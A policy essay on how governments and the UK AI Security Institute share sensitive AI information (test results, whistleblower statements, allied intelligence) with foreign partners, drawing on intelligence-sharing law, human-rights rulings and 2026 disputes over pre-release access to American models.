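The purpose of the disclosure may be to identify the three customers, because an ally cannot freeze an account, search an office or warn a victim without knowing who is involved. Masking their identities in an emergency would only add an hour of correspondence.

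Identifying victims is a common reason for releasing names. The NSA revealed about 16,700 masked American identities to other agencies in 2018, up from about 9,500 in 2017, and a US official suggested that the rise was partly due to the need to identify victims of foreign cyberattacks. Some of those people would have wanted the government to find them, even though readers of such figures tend to see each unmasking as a loss of privacy. An AI company whose model weights have been stolen might also want to be found.

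An ally rarely needs a whistleblower's name. If it wants to know whether the source is credible, British officials can share AISI's view of the source's reliability and a description such as "an employee with direct access to the system", if enough people fit it. If the ally has questions, the officials can put them to the whistleblower and send back edited answers. A good reason to reveal the name would be that the whistleblower had fled to the ally's territory and needed protection from a specific threat. Even then, only the people arranging the protection need to know it.

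### What a whistleblower loses abroad

Under Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, workers can go to an employment tribunal if their employer sacks or punishes them for a protected disclosure. A worker for a British subsidiary could still bring a claim if the statement leaked abroad. But the tribunal can't do much about a foreign parent company that tells the rest of the industry not to hire the worker, and it can't punish a foreign official who revealed the worker's name.

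Clause 24 of ControlAI's draft would go further by providing secure, anonymised reporting channels, criminal penalties for retaliation, and immunity from some prosecutions for people who report in good faith. The immunity would bind only British prosecutors. The clause also doesn't require any specific limit on what the government does with a whistleblower's identity. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive bars authorities from revealing the identity to anyone beyond the staff who handle the report, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents or the law imposes a necessary and proportionate obligation to reveal it in an investigation or court case. A British bill could copy that rule and apply it expressly to disclosures abroad.

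US law may not protect an employee of an American developer who reports a concern to a foreign government. Federal trade secrets law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, to report a suspected violation of the law. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report to the state Attorney General, the federal government or particular people within the company. Neither law mentions foreign governments. If an employee spoke to AISI, and the UK government then shared the statement with the US government, the statement could give the US authorities or the developer evidence that the employee had given trade secrets to another country. The employee might have a defence, because the federal law also covers indirect disclosures to US officials, but would have to rely on it in an American court.

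Foreign law may also make the statement harder to keep secret. A court could order the government to hand it over in a lawsuit between the whistleblower and the developer, or a parliamentary committee could demand it. If the laboratory belongs to an authoritarian state and the whistleblower's family lives in that state, disclosure could lead to worse than a lost job. Such fears can become serious, as when Iran alleged that international inspectors had leaked the names of its nuclear scientists.

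Before a whistleblower gives a statement, AISI should explain which governments might see it and in what form, and ask whether there is any country it must not go to. Whistleblowers often know better than officials which details would identify them, and can suggest what to leave out. AISI shouldn't promise absolute secrecy, since a court might order disclosure or lives might depend on sharing the statement. It can promise to ask the whistleblower before sending the statement abroad whenever there is time, and to tell them if it had to send it without asking.

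## Getting consent from the company or government that supplied the information

Like whistleblowers, companies and governments may want a say in where the information they supply goes. A developer that let AISI test its model has probably set conditions, and so has an ally that shared an intelligence report. *Originator control* is the rule that whoever supplied information decides who else may see it. Intelligence services call it the third-party rule. If the UK gives Canada a report, Canada can't show it to Japan unless the UK agrees.

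Intelligence services insist on this consent because the recipient can't tell which details are dangerous to pass on. A sentence about a laboratory's order for 20,000 chips might look harmless to Canadian officials, while British officials know that only two clerks saw the order and that one of them works for MI6. The rule also makes governments more willing to share, since telling one ally doesn't mean telling all of that ally's partners.

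### How a marking travels with a report

The United States has the most elaborate system. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, an American agency can usually pass classified information to another American agency without asking the one that produced it, unless the producer has marked it ORCON, short for "originator controlled". An agency that receives an ORCON report can use it at its own headquarters, but must ask the producer before sending it to another organisation or copying any part of it into a new report. Otherwise, an official could copy the secret into a new document and send that instead.

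The marking NOFORN means that no foreign government or foreign national may see the text. "REL TO", followed by country codes, lists the governments that may. The United States can share a report marked "REL TO USA, GBR" with Britain but not with France, and Britain can't pass it to France either.

An official who wants an exception sends the originator a release request, which should include the exact words to be released, the recipient, the reason and a deadline. The originator can agree, refuse or offer a safer version. American agencies often write the safer version in advance and put it below a "tear line", so that the recipient can pass on the text below the line but not the rest. If the deadline passes without a reply, the official still can't release the information. British agencies also ask for permission to *act* on a partner's intelligence, because an action such as a raid can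 reveal as much as quoting the intelligence would.

Reports built from several sources are harder. Suppose AISI writes four paragraphs about a dangerous model:

1. AISI's own test result.
2. Extracts from the developer's internal logs.
3. A summary of an allied intelligence report.
4. A conclusion that draws on all of these.

Each paragraph has its own marking, and the page takes the most restrictive of them. The official can release paragraph 1 if AISI's agreement with the developer allows it. The official needs the developer's consent to release paragraph 2 and the ally's consent to release paragraph 3. Releasing paragraph 4 requires consent from both, even if it quotes neither source, unless the official can rewrite it to rely only on paragraph 1. The simplest way to avoid needing both consents is to write a separate conclusion for each source from the start.

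Originator control can also prevent recipients from checking bad information. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Germany's foreign intelligence service sent the United States an Iraqi defector's reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The Germans wouldn't let the Americans question the defector, codenamed Curveball, properly. He had invented the laboratories, but the United States cited them at the United Nations in its case for war. An official who holds item E, the allied report on a foreign laboratory, should therefore ask the ally how reliable the report is as well as who may see it.

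### The Binyam Mohamed case

The best-known British dispute about originator control arose from the detention of Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian citizen who had lived in Britain. Pakistani officials arrested him at Karachi airport in April 2002, and an MI5 officer questioned him in the city in May. Mohamed said that the US then sent him to Morocco, where interrogators tortured him, and later to Afghanistan. The US moved him to Guantánamo Bay in 2004.

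In 2008, US military prosecutors charged him with terrorism offences that could carry the death penalty. His lawyers asked the High Court in London to order the British government to hand over 42 documents, which they hoped would show that he had confessed under torture. They relied on the *Norwich Pharmacal* principle, under which someone who becomes involved in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, may have to give the victim information about it.

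The court ruled in August 2008 that Mohamed was in principle entitled to this help, but it left out of its public judgment seven short paragraphs summarising what American officials had told British intelligence about his treatment. The US later gave his American lawyers documents and dropped the charges, so the dispute became about whether the public could read those paragraphs.

American officials warned that publication could damage intelligence sharing. In February 2009 the judges reluctantly kept the paragraphs secret because David Miliband, the Foreign Secretary, had told them the threat was real. In October they changed their minds. Miliband appealed and lost, and the Court of Appeal published the paragraphs on 10 February 2010.

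The text disclosed that American interviewers had deprived Mohamed of sleep, shackled him during interviews and played on his fear that they would make him "disappear", and that this was arguably at least cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It named no agents and described no methods of collecting intelligence. By then, an American judge had also published findings that accepted much of his account. Miliband told MPs that the government would have won the appeal without her ruling. The Court of Appeal also said that no British government can promise an ally absolute confidentiality, because a court may have to override it in the interests of justice.

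The White House still objected, saying that it was deeply disappointed, that it had shared the information in confidence, and that the judgment would affect its future decisions. Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, called the decision unhelpful but said the two countries would remain united against extremism. Sharing continued, though Kenneth Clarke, the British Justice Secretary, said in 2012 that he was sure the Americans had begun to cut back on what they disclosed. The public cannot check how much they held back, or for how long.

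Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013. Section 17 stops courts from ordering disclosure of "sensitive information" in *Norwich Pharmacal* cases. The term covers anything an intelligence service holds or supplied, anything derived from it, and any other information whose disclosure a minister certifies would harm national security or international relations. A court can review the certificate. The Act also lets judges in civil cases hear sensitive evidence in closed sessions, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the excluded party's interests.

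If item E came from an allied intelligence service through MI6, section 17 protects it automatically. If the same facts came to AISI from CAISI, which is not an intelligence service, a minister might have to issue a certificate to protect them, so it helps to record how each report arrived. The Act only protects information from certain court orders, and doesn't give officials permission to send item E anywhere.

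The US government complained about seven paragraphs that revealed no source and whose substance an American court had largely made public. An official who sends item E to another country without permission, because nothing in it seems harmful, should expect a similar complaint.

### What is public about developers' agreements

Companies protect the information they supply through contracts and the duty of confidence. The public knows very little about the terms companies have agreed with the institutes.

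In August 2024 the US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, and that it planned to give the companies feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The companies presumably expected the British institute to see some findings. The announcement gives no confidentiality terms, so it is unclear whether the US institute could show a result to a third government, or whether the developer could check the result first.

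The British government is no more forthcoming. Ministers told MPs that AISI evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

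An official handling a real case can read the agreement itself. The most important question is whether it restricts only what the developer handed over, such as logs and access credentials, or also AISI's own findings. The official should also check for a notice period and an exception for emergencies or disclosure to allies.

#### The practical veto

A developer that dislikes a disclosure can withhold its next model from AISI, even if the agreement allowed the disclosure. AISI can't require access to the model or stop its release. In a debate reported in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay such launches. The minister replied that the government had worked with the National Cyber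 Security Centre (NCSC) to advise companies on the risks, but did not promise a new power.

Developers benefit from AISI too, which limits their veto. When Anthropic had to defend the safeguards on one of those models in June 2026, it cited testing by AISI and others. A company that stopped cooperating over one warning to Canada would lose free expert scrutiny and some credibility. It might still stop cooperating if the warning was wrong, or if it first heard about the warning from a journalist.

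#### What compulsory powers would change

In the EU, by contrast, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act allow the AI Office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, cites these powers and notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

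With similar powers, AISI wouldn't have to fear losing access each time it made an unwelcome disclosure. But developers might volunteer less beyond what the law required, and their informal help is valuable when testers need to understand an unfamiliar model quickly. The statute would also limit disclosure. The test results clause in ControlAI's draft bill, for example, would allow disclosure of conclusions but not methods. Conditions set by Parliament would therefore replace the developer's consent, and they might sometimes leave an official less free to share information than a generous contract would.

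They would also do little about another government's objections. Most of the leading developers are American, and in 2026 the US government twice restricted what they could share abroad.

### The 2026 disputes over American models

#### June: the export order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models before release. Tech Policy Press reported that the order expressly ruled out a mandatory licensing system. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos 5, its more restricted cybersecurity model.

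Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the US. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

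Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find too. Administration officials, however, said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

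The legal basis for the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on powers over emerging technologies and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A customer with staff in Canada challenged the order in court.

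AISI had tested both models before their launch, but while the order lasted, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let AISI's British staff use either model again. The order also covered re-exports. If the US government applied the same reasoning to technical material AISI already held, an official might need an American licence to send some of it from London to Tokyo, even if the developer agreed. No such case is publicly known.

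On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) described this as the end of an 18-day standoff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

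#### September: American testers first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, called this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote about this to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as saying that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI was talking to its industry partners daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The published extracts mention no request from Washington.

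Later in the month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had made such a request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US had tested them. A senior American official, whom Politico did not name, said the US wanted to secure its own systems first. Mint quotes the official as adding that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

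The American reason has some basis, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous to American hospitals too, and a short head start lets defenders fix weaknesses before more people have access. But AISI is a small, vetted group of testers, and a delay also keeps the US from learning about any flaws AISI would have found. The claim that this was always the policy is difficult to check. AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which fits such a policy only if American testers saw each of them first.

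The British government responded publicly that these risks "do not stop at national borders" and that AISI continued to work closely with the US and both companies.

#### October and after

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. AISI would again have access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Narayan, according to the summary of the report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) states that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

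Narayan confirmed the outcome on the record the next day. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Neither government has published any terms.

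Access did resume for at least one company. On 1 December AISI published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that, according to OpenAI, AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November.

| Date | Event | Confirmed on the record | Unconfirmed, or from unnamed officials |
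|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Order suspending foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement; later Commerce Department letters | How serious the jailbreak was; Amazon's role |
| 1 September | AISI doesn't get Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete's letter | Whether the White House request was the reason |
| September | Request that US testers go first | No named official | The request itself and the reason for it |
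| 11–12 October | AISI's access restored | Narayan's speech | The terms of the deal; whether US testers still go first |
| 1 December | AISI publishes results for OpenAI's models | AISI; OpenAI on pre-release testing | Whether Anthropic has also resumed sharing |

The evidence better supports calling the September measure a request than an order or a ban, the terms some newspapers used. The difference matters to a developer's lawyers because a company can legally refuse a request. But after June, Anthropic knew what the government could do to a company that displeased it.

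The ordinary rules of originator control don't provide for this situation. The US government neither built the models nor wrote AISI's reports, yet it could decide whether the information was produced at all. An official planning to send a finding about an American model to a third country would be wise to tell the US government as well as the developer, even where no rule requires it.

### Agreeing on consent in advance

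Much of the trouble in June came from improvisation. Hersman (2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*) called it a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went, without a shared set of facts. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes an AI threat fusion centre for the US, where government and frontier developers would routinely share information about threats. Companies know what their models can do and intelligence agencies know what hostile groups are trying to do, but each usually lacks the other's information.

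She thinks biology makes this urgent. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and agencies already have ways to exchange unclassified reports about them. Biological attacks are rare, intelligence about them is highly classified, and no comparable channel exists. If a model came close to helping a state build a biological weapon, the developer might not know which of the model's capabilities mattered most.

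The proposal addresses a gap, but it concerns sharing within the US and could make sharing with allies harder. A report that combined a developer's logs with classified intelligence would need both suppliers' consent before it could be sent to the UK government. A centre of this kind should therefore write a releasable version of each warning at the same time as the full one, with a tear line separating the two.

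AISI could do something similar on a smaller scale by negotiating consent before it tests a model. For example, a developer might agree that AISI can give named allies a short conclusion 24 hours after showing it to the developer, or immediately if an attack is under way. The developer could correct mistakes but couldn't block the warning. Some developers would refuse, but most would probably find this easier to accept as a standard clause than during a crisis, when their lawyers would want to examine the wording closely.

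### Item B: the tests

Several suppliers may have a claim on item B, the test tasks and methods, even though it looks like AISI's own property. AISI's December results, for example, came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the models had to break into. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the network with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped to review its security design. The models ran with their safeguards disabled, which normally requires a developer's cooperation.

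Before giving an ally the full test, AISI would need to check its contract with SpecterOps and consult the NCSC. It would probably also need to ask OpenAI, because the logs show how an unprotected version of OpenAI's model attacks a network.

The first option is to ask everyone who supplied the information for consent. This is the right choice if the ally needs the actual tasks and can wait a few days. The developer is more likely to agree if the official asks to share a specific list of tasks with a named group of readers, rather than asking to share "the evaluation".

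The official could also make the point with independent evidence, by having AISI run its own tasks on an open-weight model and showing the ally the results. This needs no developer's consent if the model's licence allows testing, although SpecterOps might still have a claim on tasks it helped to write. But open models lag behind the best closed ones, so an open model might not have the newest and most worrying capability. The demonstration would then show the ally how AISI tests, but not that the new model is dangerous.

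Overriding the suppliers is very hard to justify for item B. In an emergency, the ally needs to know which model is involved, what an attack looks like and how to stop it. The official can usually provide this without sharing the tasks, and AISI would keep the cooperation of the developer and the contractor. The most likely exception is an attack already under way with a technique that only the test logs describe, but sharing the few log lines that let defenders recognise the technique would probably be enough.

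### Item E: the allied report

For item E, the official should ask the ally first. Close partners can answer a release request within hours, and the ally may already have a version that is safer to share. Even if the ally refuses, it may say something useful, such as "we are about to arrest the people involved", which could change the official's view of whether a warning is needed.

If the ally refuses or takes too long, the official can look for the same facts elsewhere. Suppose item E is a report that a foreign laboratory has trained a model that can attack power grids. AISI might be able to test the model if it is available, and analysts might find the laboratory's data centre in commercial satellite images or its chip purchases in trade records. The official can fairly test the new warning by asking whether someone who had never read item E could have written it from the other evidence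 alone. If the satellite images show a large building and the official knows what is inside only from item E, a warning that describes the contents would still reveal the ally's secret.

Even when a warning is properly independent, its timing can expose a source. If the UK starts asking questions about an obscure laboratory a week after reading item E, the laboratory may guess that an insider has talked. The official should tell the ally about the plan and let it object to the timing, even if it can't object to the evidence.

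The last option is to send the information without consent, and British law can allow this. Under section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, an official commits an offence by disclosing confidential information from another state without lawful authority if the disclosure is damaging, but a disclosure made in accordance with official duty has that authority. The third-party rule is mainly a promise between governments, and the consequences of breaking it are mainly political.

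In May 2017, President Trump told Russia's foreign minister about an Islamic State plot against airliners. The Washington Post reported that the partner that supplied the information hadn't given permission to share it, and other newspapers identified the partner as Israel. As president, Trump had the power to disclose American secrets, and warning Russia about terrorists was a defensible aim. But the detail he gave reportedly put the partner's source at risk, and a less detailed warning might have been enough.

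A minister considering an override should be satisfied that many lives are in danger, that the warning would arrive too late if the UK waited for an answer, and that no independent version of the warning would work. The message should contain only what the recipient must do and by when. "Disconnect these control systems from the internet before midnight" might save a power grid without mentioning the laboratory, the model or the ally. The minister should telephone the ally, if possible before the warning goes out, because the ally may have a source to move to safety.

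## Checking how the recipient will treat the information

A developer or ally that consents to a disclosure relies on the British government to choose a suitable recipient. After the disclosure, only the recipient's laws, computers and staff protect the information, and the UK can rarely check how well. The official therefore has to assess the recipient beforehand. The law on such assessments is most developed for intercepted communications, such as emails that an intelligence agency copies from an undersea cable.

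### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), campaign groups and journalists challenged the mass interception that Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights used the case to give its first specific guidance on sending intercepted material to other governments and international organisations. A state may send only material that it collected and stored in line with the Convention, and must meet four more conditions:

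1. Its law clearly sets out the circumstances in which it may send material abroad.
2. It makes sure that the recipient has safeguards capable of preventing abuse and disproportionate interference with people's rights. In particular, the recipient must store the material securely and restrict onward disclosure.
3. It gives extra protection to especially confidential material, such as a journalist's.
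4. The transfers are subject to independent control.

The court did not require the recipient to protect the material as well as the sender does, or to give an assurance before every transfer. Without these concessions, European states would have struggled to share much with the United States, where foreigners have weaker privacy rights. A standing arrangement can cover many transfers, so an official with an urgent warning doesn't have to negotiate a new assurance before sending it.

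The court accepted the UK's rules on sending material abroad, although the UK lost the case on other points, including the lack of independent approval for interception warrants. Under a published code of practice, the agencies had to take reasonable steps to ensure that a foreign recipient had procedures to protect the material and would copy, distribute and keep as little of it as possible. The recipient could not give the material to a third country without explicit agreement, and had to return or destroy it once it was no longer needed.

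The court gave particular weight to oversight. The British interception commissioner's inspectors had met Five Eyes representatives and seen a demonstration of how partners request material from GCHQ. The commissioner reported that foreign analysts had to complete the same legal training as GCHQ staff before getting access.

#### Why Sweden failed

The European Court of Human Rights decided *Centrum för rättvisa v Sweden* on the same day. A Swedish public-interest law firm had challenged interception by the FRA, Sweden's signals intelligence agency. The law let the FRA send intelligence abroad more or less whenever this was in the national interest. The court accepted that no parliament could list every situation in advance, but Swedish law did not require the FRA to weigh the effect on anyone's privacy or check whether the recipient offered even a minimum level of protection. The FRA could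 therefore have sent someone's most private details to a foreign service without breaking any rule, even if they had no real intelligence value.

The government replied that intelligence services share an interest in secrecy, so partners would be careful. The court found this insufficient. I think it was right, because a foreign service can keep a file secret and still use it to arrest the wrong person.

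A smaller chamber of the court had earlier thought that Sweden's independent inspectorate made up for the gaps. The Grand Chamber disagreed, because the inspectorate checked whether the FRA obeyed the law, and the law contained no duty to check recipients. The court found against Sweden even though nobody had shown it a case in which a foreign partner misused Swedish data. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), the missing duty was one of three failings behind the violation, along with the lack of a clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data and the lack of effective review afterwards.

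These judgments affect most of Europe, since the European Court of Human Rights counted at least 39 states that had intelligence-sharing agreements or could make them. They don't directly govern items A to D of the invented file, which don't come from interception. But Article 8 also protects the customers in item C and the whistleblower in item D, so a court would probably ask similar questions about the recipient. An official who kept a short written record of the answers would be in a much better position than Sweden was. The judgments offer little help with item B, the test methods, although a careless or hostile recipient could probably do the most damage with those.

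### British safeguards "to such extent (if any)"

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* has since replaced the interception law that the court examined. Under section 54, which covers warrants for targeted interception, a minister must ensure that overseas authorities receive the material only if requirements like the British ones will apply to it, but these need apply only "to such extent (if any)" as the minister considers appropriate. The British requirements are to keep the number of readers and copies to a minimum, and to destroy the material when there is no longer a reason to keep it.

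Section 151 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* uses the same formula for bulk interception. It also refers to one more British safeguard, the limits on which collected messages analysts may select and read. Both sections also cover foreign court cases that might reveal the interception, again to the extent, if any, that the minister thinks appropriate. The formula also appears in the Act for material the government obtains by hacking.

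A minister can't rely on "if any" to ignore the court's minimum safeguards, even though the phrase, read literally, allows a minister to decide that none are needed. Sending private messages to a recipient with no safeguards would conflict with *Big Brother Watch*. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires ministers to respect Convention rights unless an Act of Parliament leaves them no choice, and these sections leave them a choice. There is still a case for flexibility, because a one-line warning about a bomb hardly needs a destruction date and foreign legal systems differ.

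The law that the court examined in 2021 contained almost the same words. The court accepted the UK's rules because the code of practice filled the gap, so an official should read the current code together with the Act. Anyone drafting a gateway for AI information could avoid the problem by putting secure storage and limits on onward disclosure in the legislation itself, as a fixed minimum for sensitive material, and leaving only the other safeguards to the minister. Clause 35 of ControlAI's draft bill, by contrast, doesn't mention secure storage and requires limits on onward disclosure only "so far as practicable".

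### Three ways of assessing a partner

#### Dutch weighting notes

The Netherlands requires its intelligence services to assess each foreign partner in writing. The civilian service is the AIVD and the military one is the MIVD. Their assessments, called weighting notes, cover five criteria in a 2017 Act:

- how firmly the foreign service is anchored in a democratic system;
- respect for human rights;
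- the service's professionalism and reliability;
- its legal powers and technical capabilities;
- its level of data protection.

A poor score doesn't rule out cooperation, but it should lead to safeguards, such as higher-level approval, written conditions, or a ban on sharing data about certain topics. The services may go beyond what a note allows if they have a compelling operational reason and the minister agrees.

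This is a sensible system, but the services did not apply it well at first. *The AIVD and MIVD weighting notes for the international cooperation* (2018), by CTIVD, the committee that oversees both services, examined the notes on their closest partners. Of more than 40 AIVD notes, 24 had at least one conclusion that their contents did not support. Some, for instance, rated data protection "sufficient" with too little information about the safeguards. One partner failed on both legal powers and data protection, but the AIVD called it low-risk and gave no reason. In another note, the AIVD left out information that it had known for some time and that should have led to a negative score for professionalism. The MIVD had fewer than ten notes, which were generally better, though six also failed to justify the data protection score.

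The committee partly blamed the heavy workload at the AIVD. But the rating also determined who had to approve the relationship. The minister decided on high-risk services, while the head of the AIVD could approve low-risk ones. He approved every partner in this group, including some that regularly received bulk data that nobody had yet evaluated. I suspect that any organisation with such a rule will rate many partners as low-risk to avoid the higher level of approval. The minister promised to change the approval rules and to treat failures on legal powers or data protection as high-risk.

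Even a careful note can't establish what a partner does with the information. In another 2018 report, CTIVD observed that the AIVD relied mainly on "trust and experience" for its confidence that partners wouldn't pass on its data.

CTIVD's *Over het verstrekken van persoonsgegevens aan buitenlandse diensten met een verhoogd risicoprofiel* (2021) examined disclosures of personal data to six higher-risk services over six months. The AIVD made 65 disclosures to three of the services, nearly all with approval at the right level. The MIVD made 20 to the other three, of which more than half lacked the right approval and none had an adequate written justification. The AIVD also used one justification to send data about a large group of people who did not all pose the same threat. The committee checked a sample and found some people whose data the AIVD should not have sent. The same could happen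 with item C if the official wrote one justification for all three customers and one of them turned out to be a victim.

Assessments also go out of date. DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (April 2025) reported that the Dutch services rated Austria high-risk after discovering that Russia's FSB had infiltrated the Austrian intelligence service. It also reported that there had been no official review of the conditions for sharing with the US since President Trump's inauguration in January.

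By October the heads of both services had told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they were sharing less with the US and working more closely with European partners (DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US*, 2025). They worried that the US might politicise the information or use it to violate human rights (Asia Business Daily's *Trump's Pro-Russia Moves Prompt Netherlands to "Reduce Intelligence Sharing with U.S."*, relaying the Financial Times). An assessment should therefore have an expiry date and a list of events that reopen it sooner, such as a change of government, a purge of senior officials or the discovery of a spy.

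#### The US National Disclosure Policy

The US National Disclosure Policy governs the disclosure of classified military information to foreign governments and international organisations. A Defense Department directive sets out five criteria:

1. The disclosure is consistent with US foreign policy towards the recipient.
2. It is consistent with US military and security objectives, including if someone compromises the technology.
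3. The recipient will protect the information to substantially the same degree as the US does.
4. The US will gain at least as much as the information is worth.
5. The disclosure contains only what its purpose requires.

This test is more self-interested than the Dutch one. It has no separate criterion for human rights or data protection, though either might matter to foreign policy. Its standard of protection is stricter than the one in *Big Brother Watch*, which did not require comparable protection. American officials have to consider whether the recipient intends to protect the information and whether it is able to, so a loyal ally with badly secured computers should fail the test.

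The policy divides military information into categories, and a country can be eligible for some but not others. The US might show an ally how to operate a missile but not how to build one. The distinction works well for AI, because an ally would learn from item A what to defend against, while item B could help it build the same thing.

The policy doesn't normally cover CAISI's test results, because they are not classified military information. An American civilian official could still choose to use its criteria but would need to adjust the fourth, because a warning to a poor country may be worth sending even if the US gets nothing measurable in return.

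#### NATO and EU security agreements

NATO and the EU normally require a security agreement or arrangement before they exchange classified information with an outside country. These agreements typically cover the vetting of staff, the rooms and computers that hold the documents, which classification levels are equivalent, and what happens after a leak. Inspectors usually visit to check that the measures exist. The EU and the UK have had such an agreement since 2021.

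The main advantage of an agreement over a paper assessment is that it allows inspection, so a visitor can see whether the secure room has a lock. But an agreement shows only that a recipient can protect secrets. It doesn't show that the recipient should have them, and it doesn't oblige anyone to share them. Agreements also take far too long to negotiate during an emergency, although the EU's rules allow an exceptional release without an agreement.

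A country's defence ministry may have excellent protection while its AI institute uses ordinary office computers and employs researchers without security clearance. The official should therefore ask about the office that will receive the file, not just the country. Security agreements also protect only information that the sender has classified. If AISI leaves its test methods unclassified so that a developer's engineers can work with them, it would have to classify the copy it sends or agree separate terms to protect it.

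### The risk that information leads to mistreatment

A recipient can keep information secure and still use it to torture or kill someone. In the best-known Canadian case, the recipient was a close ally. After the attacks of September 2001, Canadian police gave American agencies inaccurate information that described Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, as an Islamic extremist. The US detained him in New York in 2002 and sent him to Syria, where officials tortured him. A Canadian inquiry concluded in 2006 that the American authorities had very likely relied on the information from Canada. Assessing only the American prison system would have missed the risk that the US would send him to a country where he would be tortured.

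The UK's rules are in *The Principles*, a 2019 government policy on detainees held by other countries. It applies when the intelligence agencies, the armed forces, the National Crime Agency or the counter-terrorism police pass on intelligence about a detainee, or pass it on to get someone detained. If staff know or believe that this will lead to torture, they must not go ahead. If they can't reduce a real risk, they must consult ministers. The presumption is against going ahead where the risk is of torture, unlawful killing or extraordinary rendition (the unlawful transfer of a person to another state for detention).

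Canada's Avoiding Complicity in Mistreatment by Foreign Entities Act, also from 2019, requires the government to issue directions to agencies including the police, the intelligence services and the foreign ministry. Under these directions, officials must not disclose information if doing so would result in a substantial risk of mistreatment, unless they can mitigate the risk, for example through assurances from the recipient. The directions are stricter than the British policy because they don't let a minister approve a disclosure despite an unmitigated risk, but the Canadian definition of mistreatment doesn't expressly mention killing or rendition.

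Such risks can arise even between the closest partners. *Dutch Reduction of Intel Sharing with U.S.*, by the private consultancy Grey Dynamics, says that Britain and Colombia followed the Netherlands in reducing intelligence sharing with the US, out of concern about complicity in violations of international law. The British government has not publicly confirmed this, so the report is weak evidence about British policy.

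The British Principles don't list AISI's department among the bodies they cover. An AISI official who wants to send a customer's name to a foreign government should apply the same test anyway, or send the name through an agency that must apply it. This also applies to item D if an ally's careless enquiry could endanger the whistleblower's relatives.

### Which criteria fit AI

The Dutch criteria and the mistreatment rules mainly address what a recipient might do to people. With AI information, the main danger may be that the recipient copies the capability. A stolen customer record harms the customers in it, but Item B could help the recipient's developers build the capability into their own models, and anyone who uses or steals those models could then have it too.

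A country with an excellent human rights record can therefore be the wrong recipient for item B. Suppose a democratic ally is spending billions on a national AI developer, and people move regularly between that company and the government's testing institute. The information can spread without anyone leaking it, because an evaluator who joins the company can't forget which approach worked and may not remember where the idea came from.

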